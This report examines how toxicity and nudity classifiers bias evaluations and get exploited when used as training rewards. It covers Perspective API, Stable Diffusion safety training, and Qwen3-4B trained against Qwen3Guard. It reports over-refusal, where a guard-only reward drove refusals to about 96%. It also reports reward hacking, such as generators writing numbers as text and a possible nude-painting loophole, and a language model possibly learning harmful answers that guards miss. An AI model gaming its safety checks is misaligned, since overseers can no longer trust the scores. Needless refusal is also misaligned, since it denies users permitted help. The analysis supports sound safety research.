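The API also exaggerated how toxic the model's replies to African American English (AAE) were. When Welbl and colleagues used the tweets as prompts, the filtered model's toxicity probability was 22% for AAE and 14% for White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity scores of 0.02 for AAE and 0.04 for White-aligned English, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 texts per group.

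Loss can miss a serious bias when developers filter outputs instead of training data. Suppose a filter lets through every text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered system then produces any given text at least ε times as often as the original model did, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens can rise by at most:

−ln(ε) / n

A filter that blocked 99% of all texts about women would raise the loss on a 100-token text about a woman by at most 0.046 per token. The loss would barely change, even though users would almost never see such a text.

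### African-American English and mentions of minorities

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found similar gaps when they applied a different set of repairs to a different model, GPT-2 medium. They tested further training on non-toxic comments, an output filter that kept the least toxic of ten continuations, PPLM, and GeDi, which uses a second, smaller language model to adjust the probability of each next token.

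The comparison of perplexity across dialects controlled for topic by using pairs of tweets that expressed the same content in African American English and in White-aligned English. A separate set of 1,000 tweets contained words such as "gay" or "Muslim". With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on non-toxic White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on the tweets that mentioned minorities.

Without GeDi, perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English. As Xu and colleagues increased GeDi's strength, the ratio rose to almost 400. At GeDi's default strength, perplexity was nearly infinite. Perplexity can rise sharply when a model gives almost no probability to some of the words in a text, so these figures don't mean that the model's replies became hundreds of times worse.

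The test may understate the problem for some kinds of text. Xu and colleagues used the Perspective API to remove toxic tweets from their test sets, which also removed any harmless tweets that the API wrongly flagged. The repaired models probably performed especially badly on many of those.

Crowdworkers then compared continuations from the repaired models with those from GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They rated every repaired model as less toxic, but most continuations as less fluent. Quality was consistently lower for AAE prompts. Every repaired model was more likely than GPT-2 to go off topic on these prompts, and raters preferred GeDi's continuations for staying on topic half as often as they did with White-aligned prompts.

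### From biased labels to biased models

Xu and colleagues trace these failures to the labelled comments behind all four repairs. Many abusive comments target minorities, so words for those groups appear more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones. Labellers who don't know AAE also tend to mistake it for abuse. A classifier trained on these labels learns that the words and the dialect are evidence of toxicity. In one of Jigsaw's early tests, as Hartmann and colleagues recount, "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. (Image classifiers have comparable biases about women and skin tone.)

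Each repair passes on the error differently. Further training on comments labelled non-toxic gives the model little text in AAE or about minorities, so it gets worse at predicting such text. PPLM and GeDi lower the probability of words that their classifier or second model associates with toxicity. An output filter discards continuations that contain such words, without changing the model. In every case, a stronger repair also puts more weight on the mistaken association, which is an example of causal Goodhart failure.

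The explanation is plausible, but Xu and colleagues did not test it by correcting the labels and repeating the repairs. They acknowledge that some of the damage had another cause, since the repairs used website comments and the tests used tweets. AAE is rare in ordinary training data, so the change from comments to tweets may disrupt a model more easily on AAE text. That would not explain why Welbl and colleagues saw the largest increase on the Hispanic-American sentences, which their standard model had predicted best.

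Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that filtering training data with the Perspective API could remove text by African-American authors. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind nevertheless reported using the API this way. Researchers often used the same API to evaluate language models, so a model trained on the filtered data could score well partly because the filtering and the evaluation made the same errors.

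### Scores that changed over time

Google also retrained the classifier without always telling its users. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the RealToxicityPrompts texts with the API in February 2023. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the 25,000 full sentences that had scored 0.75 or higher, only about 5,000 still did.

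Many of the new scores were better. The old version had scored a sentence about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang at 0.87 and "Are you developing an IoT product" at 0.78, while the new one scored them at 0.01 and 0.02. It also detected some unusually spelled swearing that the old version had missed. But even when an update improves the scores, old and new results can't be compared.

The drift in Perspective API scores was large enough to look like a successful repair. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of UDDIA, a method for reducing language model toxicity that other researchers had published only months earlier. The expected maximum toxicity of the same text fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. For comparison, Welbl and colleagues' mildest data filter had lowered this measure by seven points on non-toxic prompts. UDDIA also looked worse relative to competing methods after the rescoring,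 so the drift did not affect all methods equally.

Rescoring also changed how models ranked on HELM, a public benchmark for language models. HELM had added models at different times and kept each one's original scores. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was less than six months old. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and 24 moved in the ranking. One OpenAI model rose from 35th place to 23rd.

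Developers can avoid this error by saving the outputs from before a repair and rescoring them alongside the new ones. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers also keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model. If those scores have changed, the maintainers need to rescore every earlier result. Both methods require the Perspective API to remain available.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the Perspective API's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and hosted services such as OpenAI's moderation endpoint, have largely replaced it. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which will let researchers compare other classifiers with Perspective on those texts. After the shutdown,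 nobody will be able to use the API to score a new model's outputs and compare them with published results.

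## Training Stable Diffusion against a nudity classifier

Researchers have also used a nudity classifier's score as a reward to train image generators, usually Stable Diffusion. This gives the generator more opportunity to learn the classifier's mistakes than any other way of using the classifier.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

A nudity classifier scores a finished picture, but Stable Diffusion typically takes about 50 denoising steps to make one, so training has to use that single score to adjust what the model does at every step. Reinforcement learning does this by treating each step as a decision. The model receives the unfinished picture xₜ, the prompt c and the number of steps left, t, and produces a slightly cleaner picture, xₜ₋₁. Only the final picture, x₀, receives a reward.

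Each decision has to involve chance, so that training can compare the results of different steps. The network computes an average next picture, μ, and the program adds a little random noise with standard deviation σ. The log-probability of the result is:

log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) = −‖xₜ₋₁ − μ‖² / (2σ²) + constant

The double bars stand for the distance between two pictures, so a picture close to μ is more probable than one far from it. Many newer generators add no noise after the start. Liu, He and Li (2026) explain in their survey, *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, that developers have to add noise back before they can train such a model this way.

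The goal is to increase the average reward, J. The policy-gradient formula gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters:

∇J = average of [ r(x₀, c) × sum over all steps of ∇ log p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) ]

∇ means the gradient, the change in the parameters that increases a quantity fastest. For a single step, ∇ log p is the change that makes the same step more likely. The sum adds these changes for every step that led to the picture. The reward r multiplies the total, so a picture with a reward of 2 has twice the influence of one with a reward of 1, and a negative reward makes the picture's steps less likely. The average is over many prompts and pictures.

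The formula follows from two facts. The probability of a series of steps is the product of the steps' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The gradient of any probability p equals p × ∇ log p, so a program can estimate ∇J from the pictures the model generates.

The policy gradient uses the reward only as a number, so it doesn't need the classifier's gradient. The classifier can therefore count body parts, apply a hard threshold or run on another company's server. Classifier guidance, which OpenAI used in DALL·E 3, does need that gradient, and following it can lead directly to images that the classifier misjudges. A policy gradient can only reinforce errors that appear by chance in the generator's own images, but once an error receives a high reward, training makes it more common.

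The method's main weakness is that all the denoising steps share one reward, even though early steps set the layout and later steps fill in the details. Training needs many images to average out the resulting noise in the training signal.

### ShieldDiff

Han, Mohamed and Li (2024), in *ShieldDiff*, applied this method to nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used an algorithm called DDPO, which Black, Janner and colleagues had introduced in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The reward has two parts, roughly as follows:

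reward = CLIP score − sum over body parts of (weight × NudeNet score)

The weights are larger for more revealing body parts, though the paper does not list their values. The CLIP score measures how well the picture matches the prompt.

Without the CLIP term, the pictures lost quality and followed their prompts less closely. A nudity penalty alone rewards a clothed person, an empty room and a grey blur equally, so nothing stops training from drifting towards the blur. The paper shows this decline only in example pictures, but a later experiment, described below, measured a similar collapse.

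Han and colleagues compared ShieldDiff with several other ways of removing nudity from Stable Diffusion. Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) and SalUn retrain the model to forget a concept, and SalUn concentrates on the parameters that matter most for that concept. SafeGen trains the model to turn nude images into mosaics. Safe Latent Diffusion changes no parameters and steers each denoising step away from a written description of unsafe content.

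The removal rate in the table is the share of pictures in which NudeNet found no unsafe body part. I2P refers only to the sexual prompts in the I2P collection, and DiffusionDB and NSFW-list are two other sources of prompts. FID measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from real photographs, so lower is better. The FID scores here are for pictures generated from harmless captions.

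| | Removal, I2P | Removal, DiffusionDB | Removal, NSFW-list | CLIP score, I2P | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | – | – | – | 27.28 | 19.6 |
| ESD | 99.1% | 98.7% | 100% | 24.39 | 21.2 |
| SalUn | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 19.07 | 38.2 |
| SafeGen | 83.3% | 86.8% | 98.5% | 24.18 | 20.6 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (maximum) | 97.1% | 97.3% | 95.8% | 22.64 | 36.0 |
| ShieldDiff | 97.8% | 97.6% | 97.7% | 26.05 | 24.6 |

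SalUn removed all the nudity that NudeNet could detect on I2P, but often by drawing a random clothed person regardless of the prompt. Its FID was nearly twice that of the original model. ESD beat ShieldDiff on all three removal rates and on FID. Han and colleagues object that ESD produces a wood-like texture for many prompts, and that SafeGen masks the picture even for the prompt "beautiful woman". ShieldDiff does better at keeping the requested scene, as its CLIP score on the sexual prompts suggests.

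The table has no removal rate for the unmodified model. If NudeNet had already found no nudity in, say, 70% of that model's pictures, then 97.8% would be a much smaller improvement than it looks.

### NudeNet as both reward and metric

ShieldDiff's removal rate shows that, after training, the model produces few pictures that NudeNet flags. It doesn't measure how many nude pictures NudeNet misses. The metric also favours ShieldDiff over the other methods in the table, since none of them learned from NudeNet's scores.

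The CLIP score has the same problem, because it is the other half of the reward. Han and colleagues also propose a new metric that multiplies the CLIP score by 1 minus the highest nudity score, which combines the two quantities that training optimised. FID is the only measure in the table that was not part of the reward, and ShieldDiff has a worse FID than the original model, ESD and SafeGen.

Together, the two parts of the reward can favour nude images that NudeNet misses. If the prompt asks for a nude woman, NudeNet penalises a nude photograph, while a picture of a clothed woman avoids the penalty but matches the prompt less well. A nude oil painting that NudeNet fails to recognise may earn the highest reward, because it matches the prompt and avoids the penalty. This is plausible, since NudeNet missed most of the painted nudes in Riccio and colleagues' test. ShieldDiff's example pictures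 include paintings, sketches and sculptures without nudity, but the paper doesn't report how often the model avoids nudity in these media.

Han and colleagues used an automated search for prompts that get past safety measures. NudeNet flagged 3.3% of ShieldDiff's pictures, compared with 6.8% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 18.7% for SafeGen. They then checked the flagged ShieldDiff pictures by eye and found that all of them were false alarms. This check could only lower the estimate of how many pictures contained nudity, because it left out the pictures that NudeNet hadn't flagged.

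ShieldDiff helped less when the input was already a nude picture. Han and colleagues had each model redraw 800 such pictures. They report summed NudeNet detection scores of 1.29 for ShieldDiff, 1.46 for SafeGen and 1.56 for ESD. If these are averages per picture, as their size suggests, a typical ShieldDiff result still contained at least one part that NudeNet recognised as nude.

### A safety direction in CLIP space

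A reward for matching the prompt works against safety whenever the prompt is a request for nudity. In *SafeDiffusion-R1*, Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) changed the reward to reduce this conflict. They also trained Stable Diffusion 1.4, but their reward used HPSv2, a version of CLIP adapted to predict which pictures people prefer, rather than NudeNet or any other ready-made safety classifier.

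They began with five safe phrases, such as "appropriate image", and three phrases describing nudity or explicit content. HPSv2 turns each phrase into an embedding. The safety direction v runs from the average unsafe embedding to the average safe one:

v = (average safe − average unsafe) / ‖average safe − average unsafe‖

The division gives v a length of 1. A prompt counts as unsafe if its embedding z points away from v, meaning that z · v is negative. The dot stands for the inner product, which for vectors of length 1 is the cosine similarity. The program then shifts the embedding of an unsafe prompt towards safety and compares the picture's embedding, w, with the result:

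reward = w · (z + αv) / ‖z + αv‖

Kumar and colleagues set the strength α to 0.5. For safe prompts, the reward is w · z. The shift affects only the reward, and the generator still receives the original prompt.

Multiplying out the top of the fraction gives w · z + α(w · v). The reward is therefore the picture's match with the original prompt plus half its match with the safety direction, up to a factor that is the same for every picture made from that prompt. In an invented example, a nude picture might score 0.30 for the prompt and −0.05 for safety, while a clothed one scores 0.26 and 0.05. The nude picture would score higher on the prompt alone, but with the shift it gets 0.275 and the clothed one gets 0.285.

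Kumar and colleagues say that this removes the need for a separately trained safety classifier. But w · v is itself a harm score, with higher values meaning less harm. It is computed from a fixed model and eight phrases, much as Stable Diffusion's own safety checker compares pictures with a list of concepts. This score will also have errors, which stay the same throughout training.

#### Group-relative advantages

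SafeDiffusion-R1 compares pictures only with others made from the same prompt. In the main experiments the model produces 16 pictures per prompt, and each one's advantage replaces its reward in the policy-gradient formula:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (group's standard deviation + a tiny constant)

Four pictures with rewards of 0.20, 0.22, 0.24 and 0.26, for example, get advantages of about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3. Training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. This method, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), stops prompts with unusually high rewards from dominating the updates and needs no second network to predict the expected reward.

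Dividing by the standard deviation has the drawback of amplifying small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.2400, 0.2402, 0.2404 and 0.2406 would produce almost the same advantages as those in the example. Once all 16 pictures are harmless, training still responds at full strength to the small differences between their rewards, which may only reflect quirks of the reward model.

#### Results from two versions

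The paper's abstract reports that the share of inappropriate images fell from 48.9% to 18.07% and nudity detections fell from 646 to 15. These improvements come from different versions of the model. Both were measured on images generated from the 4,703 I2P prompts, the first with Q16 and the second with NudeNet. The "unsafe anchor" version penalises unsafe content without safe phrases. The last row of the table is calculated from the paper's counts for each body part.

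| | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Main version | "Unsafe anchor" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by Q16 | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| NudeNet detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
| Of these, breasts, genitals or buttocks | 304 | 4 | 3 |

More than half of the original 646 detections were feet, bellies and armpits. The two versions are almost equal on the parts most people would call nudity, and the main version does far better on Q16. The headline figure of 15 therefore wrongly makes the other version look safer.

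These results are more convincing than ShieldDiff's because neither Q16 nor NudeNet supplied the reward. However, the evaluation is not fully independent. Q16 and HPSv2 both use CLIP, so they may share errors. Kumar and colleagues also chose α by comparing nudity rates on a validation set. If they measured those rates with NudeNet, as they did elsewhere, then NudeNet influenced the choice of model and is not a held-out measure.

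The fall in Q16's flag rate is surprising, since nearly all the unsafe training prompts were about nudity, which Q16 does not cover. After training, Q16 flagged 17.3% of pictures from violent prompts, down from 46.3%, and 16.0% of those from hateful prompts, down from 44.2%. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that the training generalises to other harms. Some of the safe phrases describe wholesome pictures in general, so a broad effect is plausible. The model may also have become blander or less faithful to violent prompts, which would lower the rate even if it had learned nothing about violence. Human ratings of whether the pictures still showed the requested scenes would help to distinguish these explanations.

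Results on harmless prompts were mixed. The overall score on GenEval, which tests whether generated images contain the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. But the training included more than 7,100 prompts of the same kind. A version trained only on nudity prompts reached 44.12%, so roughly two-thirds of the gain probably came from training on similar prompts. The largest improvement was in drawing two requested objects, from 39.7% to 61.4%, while counting became slightly worse. FID rose from 37.4 to 52.3, a larger deterioration than with ESD, which scored 40.7 in the same test. Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to training on generated pictures, and regard it as more a change of style than a loss of quality.

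### Steering a frozen model during denoising

Both methods described so far change the generator and score only finished images. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and trains a small controller to intervene during generation.

At any point during denoising, a program can estimate the final picture by subtracting all the noise that the network currently predicts:

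estimated final picture = (current noisy picture − √(1 − ā) × predicted noise) / √ā

Here ā is the share of the original signal that remains at that step, measured as variance. Stable Diffusion does this calculation on a compressed version of the picture. The estimate is blurry at first, and in Han and Lee's tests its CLIP similarity to the finished picture did not pass 0.90 until 15 of the 50 steps were left, so the most reliable warnings come late.

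Han and Lee scored these estimates with NudeNet and OpenAI's moderation service, giving them weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Because running both at every check would be slow, they trained a small network to imitate the combined score. The controller, which has about 0.8 million parameters, receives this score every five steps along with summary statistics of the unfinished picture. It then chooses an intervention strength a between 0 and 1:

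new predicted noise = usual predicted noise − 3 × a × d

The unsafe direction d comes from comparing the network's predictions with and without a description of unsafe content. Han and Lee keep a component of d only if the user's prompt pushes in the same direction, so that the correction does not change the rest of the picture.

The controller receives a reward at each check if the harm score has fallen, minus penalties for strong interventions and for moving far from the original picture. Rewarding it at each check solves much of the problem of dividing one reward among all the steps. When Han and Lee removed the step-by-step reward, the share of unsafe pictures rose from 19% to 31%. The controller receives a further reward if the finished picture is beautiful and matches the prompt, minus a penalty for any remaining harm.

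Han and Lee used NudeNet and the moderation service for both training and the main metric, but they repeated the evaluation with Q16, which was not used in training. The table shows the share of pictures flagged on 647 ordinary unsafe prompts, first by the training classifiers and then by Q16. SAFREE is an existing method that needs no training.

| Flagged by training classifiers / Q16 | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
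|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 41% / 43% | 42% / 44% | 44% / 45% |
| SAFREE | 21% / 23% | 20% / 22% | 23% / 22% |
| Han and Lee's controller | 21% / 20% | 19% / 18% | 23% / 22% |

The improvement was about the same on the held-out judge as on the training classifiers, so there is no sign here that the controller learned to exploit those classifiers. One likely reason is that the controller makes only about ten choices per picture, each a single number, whereas ShieldDiff's training could change how the generator draws anything. The controller's advantage over SAFREE is small on these prompts, between zero and four points as measured by Q16, and was three to five points on prompts designed to evade safety measures.

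Q16 can't confirm the reduction in nudity, however, because it doesn't cover sexual content. It is also unclear how the OpenAI model scored images for training, since the paper names it as "text-moderation-latest", an older version that accepts only text.

Anyone who runs the generator themselves can leave out the controller, and the generator will then behave as before. Han and Lee also acknowledge that the controller is unlikely to recognise harms that its two training classifiers miss.

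### How image generators exploit rewards

The best-known example of exploitation comes from Black and colleagues' DDPO paper. They rewarded pictures in which LLaVA, a vision-language model, recognised the requested number of animals. For prompts such as "six turtles", the generator learned to add text loosely resembling the number instead of drawing six turtles. LLaVA read the text and still gave the pictures a high score. When Black and colleagues instead rewarded pictures that were hard to compress, the generator eventually produced meaningless noise.

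A generator trained against a nudity classifier could learn similar shortcuts, such as producing images in a painted style or as a grid of small pictures. These would be harder to notice than a misspelled number because they could look like an ordinary change of style.

Liu and colleagues write that in longer training runs, the reward usually keeps rising while the pictures develop artefacts, oversaturated colours and a monotonous style. Rewards for beauty tend to produce extreme contrast and colour, while rewards for matching the prompt can deform objects. In one case, a generator distorted lettering in ways that raised its score from a text-recognition program. Some artefacts begin with the random noise that training requires, because a reward model can score leftover noise as if it were fine texture.

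Training can also reduce variety. If a reward model gives slightly higher scores to one kind of face or composition, repeated updates can make nearly every picture look that way. Most of this evidence concerns rewards for beauty or accuracy, but it is relevant to safety training because ShieldDiff, SafeDiffusion-R1 and Han and Lee's controller all include a reward for matching the prompt.

In SafeDiffusion-R1, Kumar and colleagues replaced the short list of anchor phrases describing what counts as safe with a longer, more varied list written by ChatGPT. The model then became much worse at drawing what users asked for, and its GenEval score fell to 10.8%, about a quarter of the original model's.

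### Remedies and their evidence

#### KL penalties

For a single denoising step with the same noise level in both models, the KL penalty on moving away from a reference model has a simple form:

KL = ‖μ(new model) − μ(reference model)‖² / (2σ²)

The penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two models' average next pictures. It applies to every kind of change, so it also discourages removing nudity.

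Kumar and colleagues describe a penalty on moving too far from the previous round of training. This slows the model's drift but does not limit the total drift over hundreds of rounds, which may be why the penalty did not prevent the rise in FID. A penalty measured from the original model would limit the total, but the model would also keep more of the unwanted behaviour.

Liu and colleagues describe an alternative, DDRL, that uses real pictures as the reference. Its penalty rises when the generator assigns a low probability to pictures that are common in the data, so it directly discourages forgetting. They tested it with more than a million GPU hours and 10,000 human evaluations, which makes it one of the best-supported remedies in the survey. For safety training, the reference pictures would have to exclude nudity, or the penalty would teach the generator to draw it again. Any errors in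 the filter used to exclude it would then affect this stage too.

#### Penalties for uncertain scores

Another method, GARDO, reduces the reward for pictures on which the reward model is uncertain, on the theory that exploitation tends to happen on unfamiliar pictures, where high scores are unreliable. Liu and colleagues report that GARDO makes training more stable but give no figures. It would help most with extremal Goodhart failures, in which the generator produces pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on. It would do little about a classifier that is confidently wrong, such as one that gives a nude painting a harm score of 0.01 and passes it.

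#### Mixed rewards

The evidence for combining several rewards is more direct. Kumar and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion with different rewards and tested the resulting models on nudity prompts. The unsafe score comes from NudeNet, and lower is better. The FID values are much higher than those above because they come from a different test, so they can be compared only within the table.

| Reward | Mean unsafe score | CLIP score | FID |
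|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.99 | 27.07 | 90.9 |
| Penalty for matching unsafe prompts, nothing else | 0.018 | 23.31 | 167.5 |
| Reward for matching harmless prompts, penalty for unsafe ones | 0.246 | 28.76 | 99.6 |
| The same, with a further penalty from LLaVA | 0.151 | 28.44 | 103.4 |
| Safety direction | 0.002 | 28.74 | 98.5 |

The penalty on its own almost eliminated nudity, but it left blurred pictures with little recognisable structure. The CLIP term in ShieldDiff is meant to prevent this collapse. Adding a reward for harmless prompts restored the pictures but let much more nudity through. The safety direction did well on both nudity and picture quality. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the penalty, because that version trained on about 1,500 unsafe prompts and no harmless ones, while the others also had about 7,000 harmless prompts. Some of the damage to its pictures may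 come from the lack of harmless prompts rather than from the penalty itself.

Han and Lee found a milder version of the same effect. Without the final reward for beauty, prompt matching and safety, their controller still reduced unsafe pictures to 22%, but FID worsened from 15.8 to 18.4. Image quality probably suffered less because the controller can only adjust a frozen model.

Other mixed rewards target particular defects. Liu and colleagues describe a small model that detects common artefacts and subtracts points for them. They also describe DisCo, which penalises faces that look too similar when a prompt specifies several people. DisCo raised the share of distinct faces from below 50% to 98.6%.

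A mixed reward protects only the qualities it includes. A generator could score well on NudeNet, CLIP and an aesthetic score while drawing fewer women, and none of the measures in the table would show this. Developers could check by generating pictures from neutral prompts such as "a person at the beach" before and after training, and counting how many show women.

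## Training Qwen3-4B with a guard model as the reward

A language model trained against a safety classifier can earn a good score by refusing requests. Refusals rarely contain anything harmful, so a reward for safety alone favours them, much as a nudity penalty alone favoured blurred pictures. Taken far enough, this leads to over-refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests. Qwen (2025), Alibaba's AI team, ran into this problem when it trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, using the verdicts of its own guard model, Qwen3Guard, as the reward.

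### Three labels and a refusal check

Qwen3Guard labels an answer safe, controversial or unsafe based on both the answer and its prompt, whereas the Perspective API scored each text without context. Unsafe answers contain prohibited content, such as instructions for violence or hacking. Controversial answers aren't explicitly harmful but could be risky or offensive depending on the context or audience. The guard also labels an answer a refusal if it declines or doesn't comply with the request.

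Qwen trained the guard on more than 1.19 million prompts and answers. People labelled some, and Qwen labelled the rest by majority vote among several larger Qwen models, including Qwen3-235B. To find controversial cases, Qwen split the data in half and trained strict and permissive models on each half by varying the proportion of safe examples. If the strict and permissive models gave different labels to an example from the other half, Qwen marked it controversial.

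Users can decide whether controversial content counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The better choice depends on whose definition of harm they want to match. On the Aegis prompts, the 4-billion-parameter guard had an F1 of 90.8% in strict mode and 76.3% in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it had an F1 of 68.3% in strict mode and 80.7% in loose mode.

Qwen used this 4-billion-parameter version as the reward. In strict mode, its F1 on answers ranged from 69.8% to 92.7% across seven English test sets, so the reward contained a fair number of errors. The refusal check caught 98.4% of the refusals in the WildGuardTest test set, but about one in six answers it labelled as refusals were not refusals.

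### Choosing the training prompts

The Qwen team took the training prompts from the harmful requests in WildJailbreak, a collection that also includes harmless requests resembling them. Some of the harmful requests were direct and others were disguised, for instance as fiction. Qwen3-4B wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the team discarded every prompt whose answers were all safe or all unsafe. This left 13,700 prompts for the mode in which the model writes out its thinking before answering, and 6,700 for the mode without thinking.

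These prompts are discarded because the training algorithm, GSPO, compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt, as does the GRPO method used for SafeDiffusion-R1. If all eight answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

The same step can hide a weakness in the guard. Qwen doesn't specify what judged the eight answers. If it was Qwen3Guard, the guard would have marked all eight answers safe when their only harm was of a kind it always misses, and the prompts for those answers would have dropped out of the training data.

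### Two rewards

Qwen compared two rewards. The guard-only reward is:

- 1 if the guard labels both the thinking and the answer safe
- 0 otherwise

The hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score, h, from a separate model called WorldPM-Helpsteer2. The first condition that applies determines the reward:

- min(−10, h) if the thinking or the answer is unsafe
- min(−5, h) if the answer is a refusal
- h otherwise

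The min function takes the smaller of two numbers, so the reward is at most −10 for an unsafe answer and at most −5 for a refusal. Qwen doesn't specify whether a controversial answer counts as unsafe here, as it does in the guard-only reward.

The table applies both rewards to three answers to the same harmful prompt. The helpfulness scores are invented, and the advantages are calculated as if these three answers were the whole group. The example assumes that the guard labels all three correctly.

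| Answer | h | Guard-only reward | Advantage | Hybrid reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 4 | 0 | −1.4 | −10 | −1.2 |
| Refusing | −2 | 1 | 0.7 | −5 | −0.1 |
| Helpful and safe | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 2 | 1.3 |

The guard-only reward gives the refusal and the helpful answer the same score. Over many prompts, though, refusing is the better strategy, because a refusal almost always passes, while an attempt to help sometimes contains something the guard flags. The hybrid reward scores the helpful answer higher than the refusal.

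The hybrid reward also increases the reward the model can get from the guard's mistakes, as ShieldDiff's CLIP term could with NudeNet's. If the guard labels the harmful answer safe, the guard-only reward is 1, the same as for a refusal. The hybrid reward is 4, the highest of the three, because the answer gives the user what they asked for.

### Results with and without thinking

Qwen tested the models on WildJailbreak's evaluation set, which has 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. Qwen3-235B, a much larger general-purpose model, and WildGuard, a guard model developed outside Qwen, each rated safety. Qwen also used WildGuard to count refusals.

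| | Safe, according to Qwen3-235B | Safe, according to WildGuard | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without thinking** | | | |
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 86.5% | 98.1% | 5.3% |
| **With thinking** | | | |
| Before training | 43.8% | 59.0% | 6.5% |
| Guard-only reward | 99.7% | 100.0% | 95.2% |
| Hybrid reward | 83.4% | 97.4% | 6.2% |

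The guard-only reward made the model almost perfectly safe by making it refuse nearly everything in the test. The hybrid reward made the model much safer than before training, and it also refused less often. If Qwen measured safety and refusals on the same prompts, at least 81% of the hybrid-reward model's answers in non-thinking mode were safe and weren't refusals, compared with at most 3.4% for the guard-only model.

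It's unclear how much of this was over-refusal, because Qwen doesn't say which prompts it counted refusals on. It can't have used only the 210 harmless ones, at least with one answer per prompt, because no number of refusals out of 210 rounds to the hybrid model's 5.3% (11 would be 5.2% and 12 would be 5.7%). If Qwen counted refusals on all 2,210 prompts, the guard-only model must have refused at least 134 of the harmless ones. If it counted them only on the harmful prompts, the 96.6% includes no over-refusal, and the hybrid model's 5.3% doesn't show that it avoids over-refusal.

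Results on ordinary tasks show that the guard-only model didn't refuse everything. On Arena-Hard-v2, which compares answers to difficult user requests, its win rate fell only from 9.5% to 8.5% in non-thinking mode and from 13.7% to 11.7% in thinking mode. Its scores on competition mathematics rose slightly. A model that refused 96.6% of ordinary requests would have failed almost completely on both tests. The guard-only model had probably learned to refuse prompts that resemble those in WildJailbreak, so any over-refusal would mostly affect harmless requests that sound dangerous.

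The hybrid reward raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard-v2 to 10.7% in non-thinking mode and 16.6% in thinking mode. In thinking mode, its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 55.9% to 51.2%, though Qwen concludes that the model kept its general abilities.

### What the two judges disagree about

In non-thinking mode, the hybrid reward eliminated about 95% of the unsafe answers as judged by WildGuard, and 74% as judged by Qwen3-235B. The table below divides the flagged answers into two groups, assuming that Qwen3-235B, the stricter judge, also flagged everything that WildGuard flagged.

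| Share of all answers, before → after hybrid training | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by both judges | 35.3% → 1.9% | 41.0% → 2.6% |
| Flagged only by Qwen3-235B | 17.2% → 11.6% | 15.2% → 14.0% |

Training removed nearly all the answers that both judges flagged as unsafe but left most of those that only the stricter judge flagged. With thinking enabled, that second group hardly shrank.

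Qwen3-235B may simply judge borderline answers more strictly than Qwen3Guard, which labels them safe and so doesn't discourage them during training. Alternatively, the hybrid reward may have taught the model to write harmful answers that guard models miss. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

One of Qwen's examples shows how hard such answers can be to judge. The prompt is a request, supposedly for a thriller, for ways to make a relative's fall down the stairs look like an accident. Before training, Qwen3-4B described a rigged staircase and a cover-up. After hybrid training, it discussed the character's motives and guilt, and suggested leaving the cause of the fall ambiguous. The later answer is clearly less harmful, but a strict judge might still object to its advice on misdirection.

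Qwen reports no human ratings of the trained model's answers. In each mode, WildGuard passed only about 250 to 300 answers that Qwen3-235B flagged. People could read all of them to determine whether they are mostly harms that WildGuard missed or false alarms by Qwen3-235B.

### How independent the judges were

Qwen left Qwen3Guard out of the evaluation because Qwen3-4B might have learned to exploit it, but neither replacement is fully independent. Another version of the judge, Qwen3-235B, helped label Qwen3Guard's training data, so that version's errors could have entered the reward. Qwen3-4B might then have learned to write harmful answers that both the guard and the judge miss.

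The family connection doesn't seem to have made Qwen3-235B lenient, since its judgments gave lower safety rates than WildGuard's. But a judge can be strict about borderline fiction and still make the same errors as the guard on some other subject.

WildGuard comes from a different developer, but guard models from different developers can make the same mistakes. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) audited nine guard models and found that several are too likely to rate a harmful answer as safe when it contains refusal language. The problem was worst in WildGuard and less severe in Qwen3Guard. They trace it to training data in which almost every refusal is labeled harmless.

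If two judges each miss 20% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, only 4% of harmful answers get past both. If they make exactly the same errors, 20% still get through, so the second judge adds nothing.

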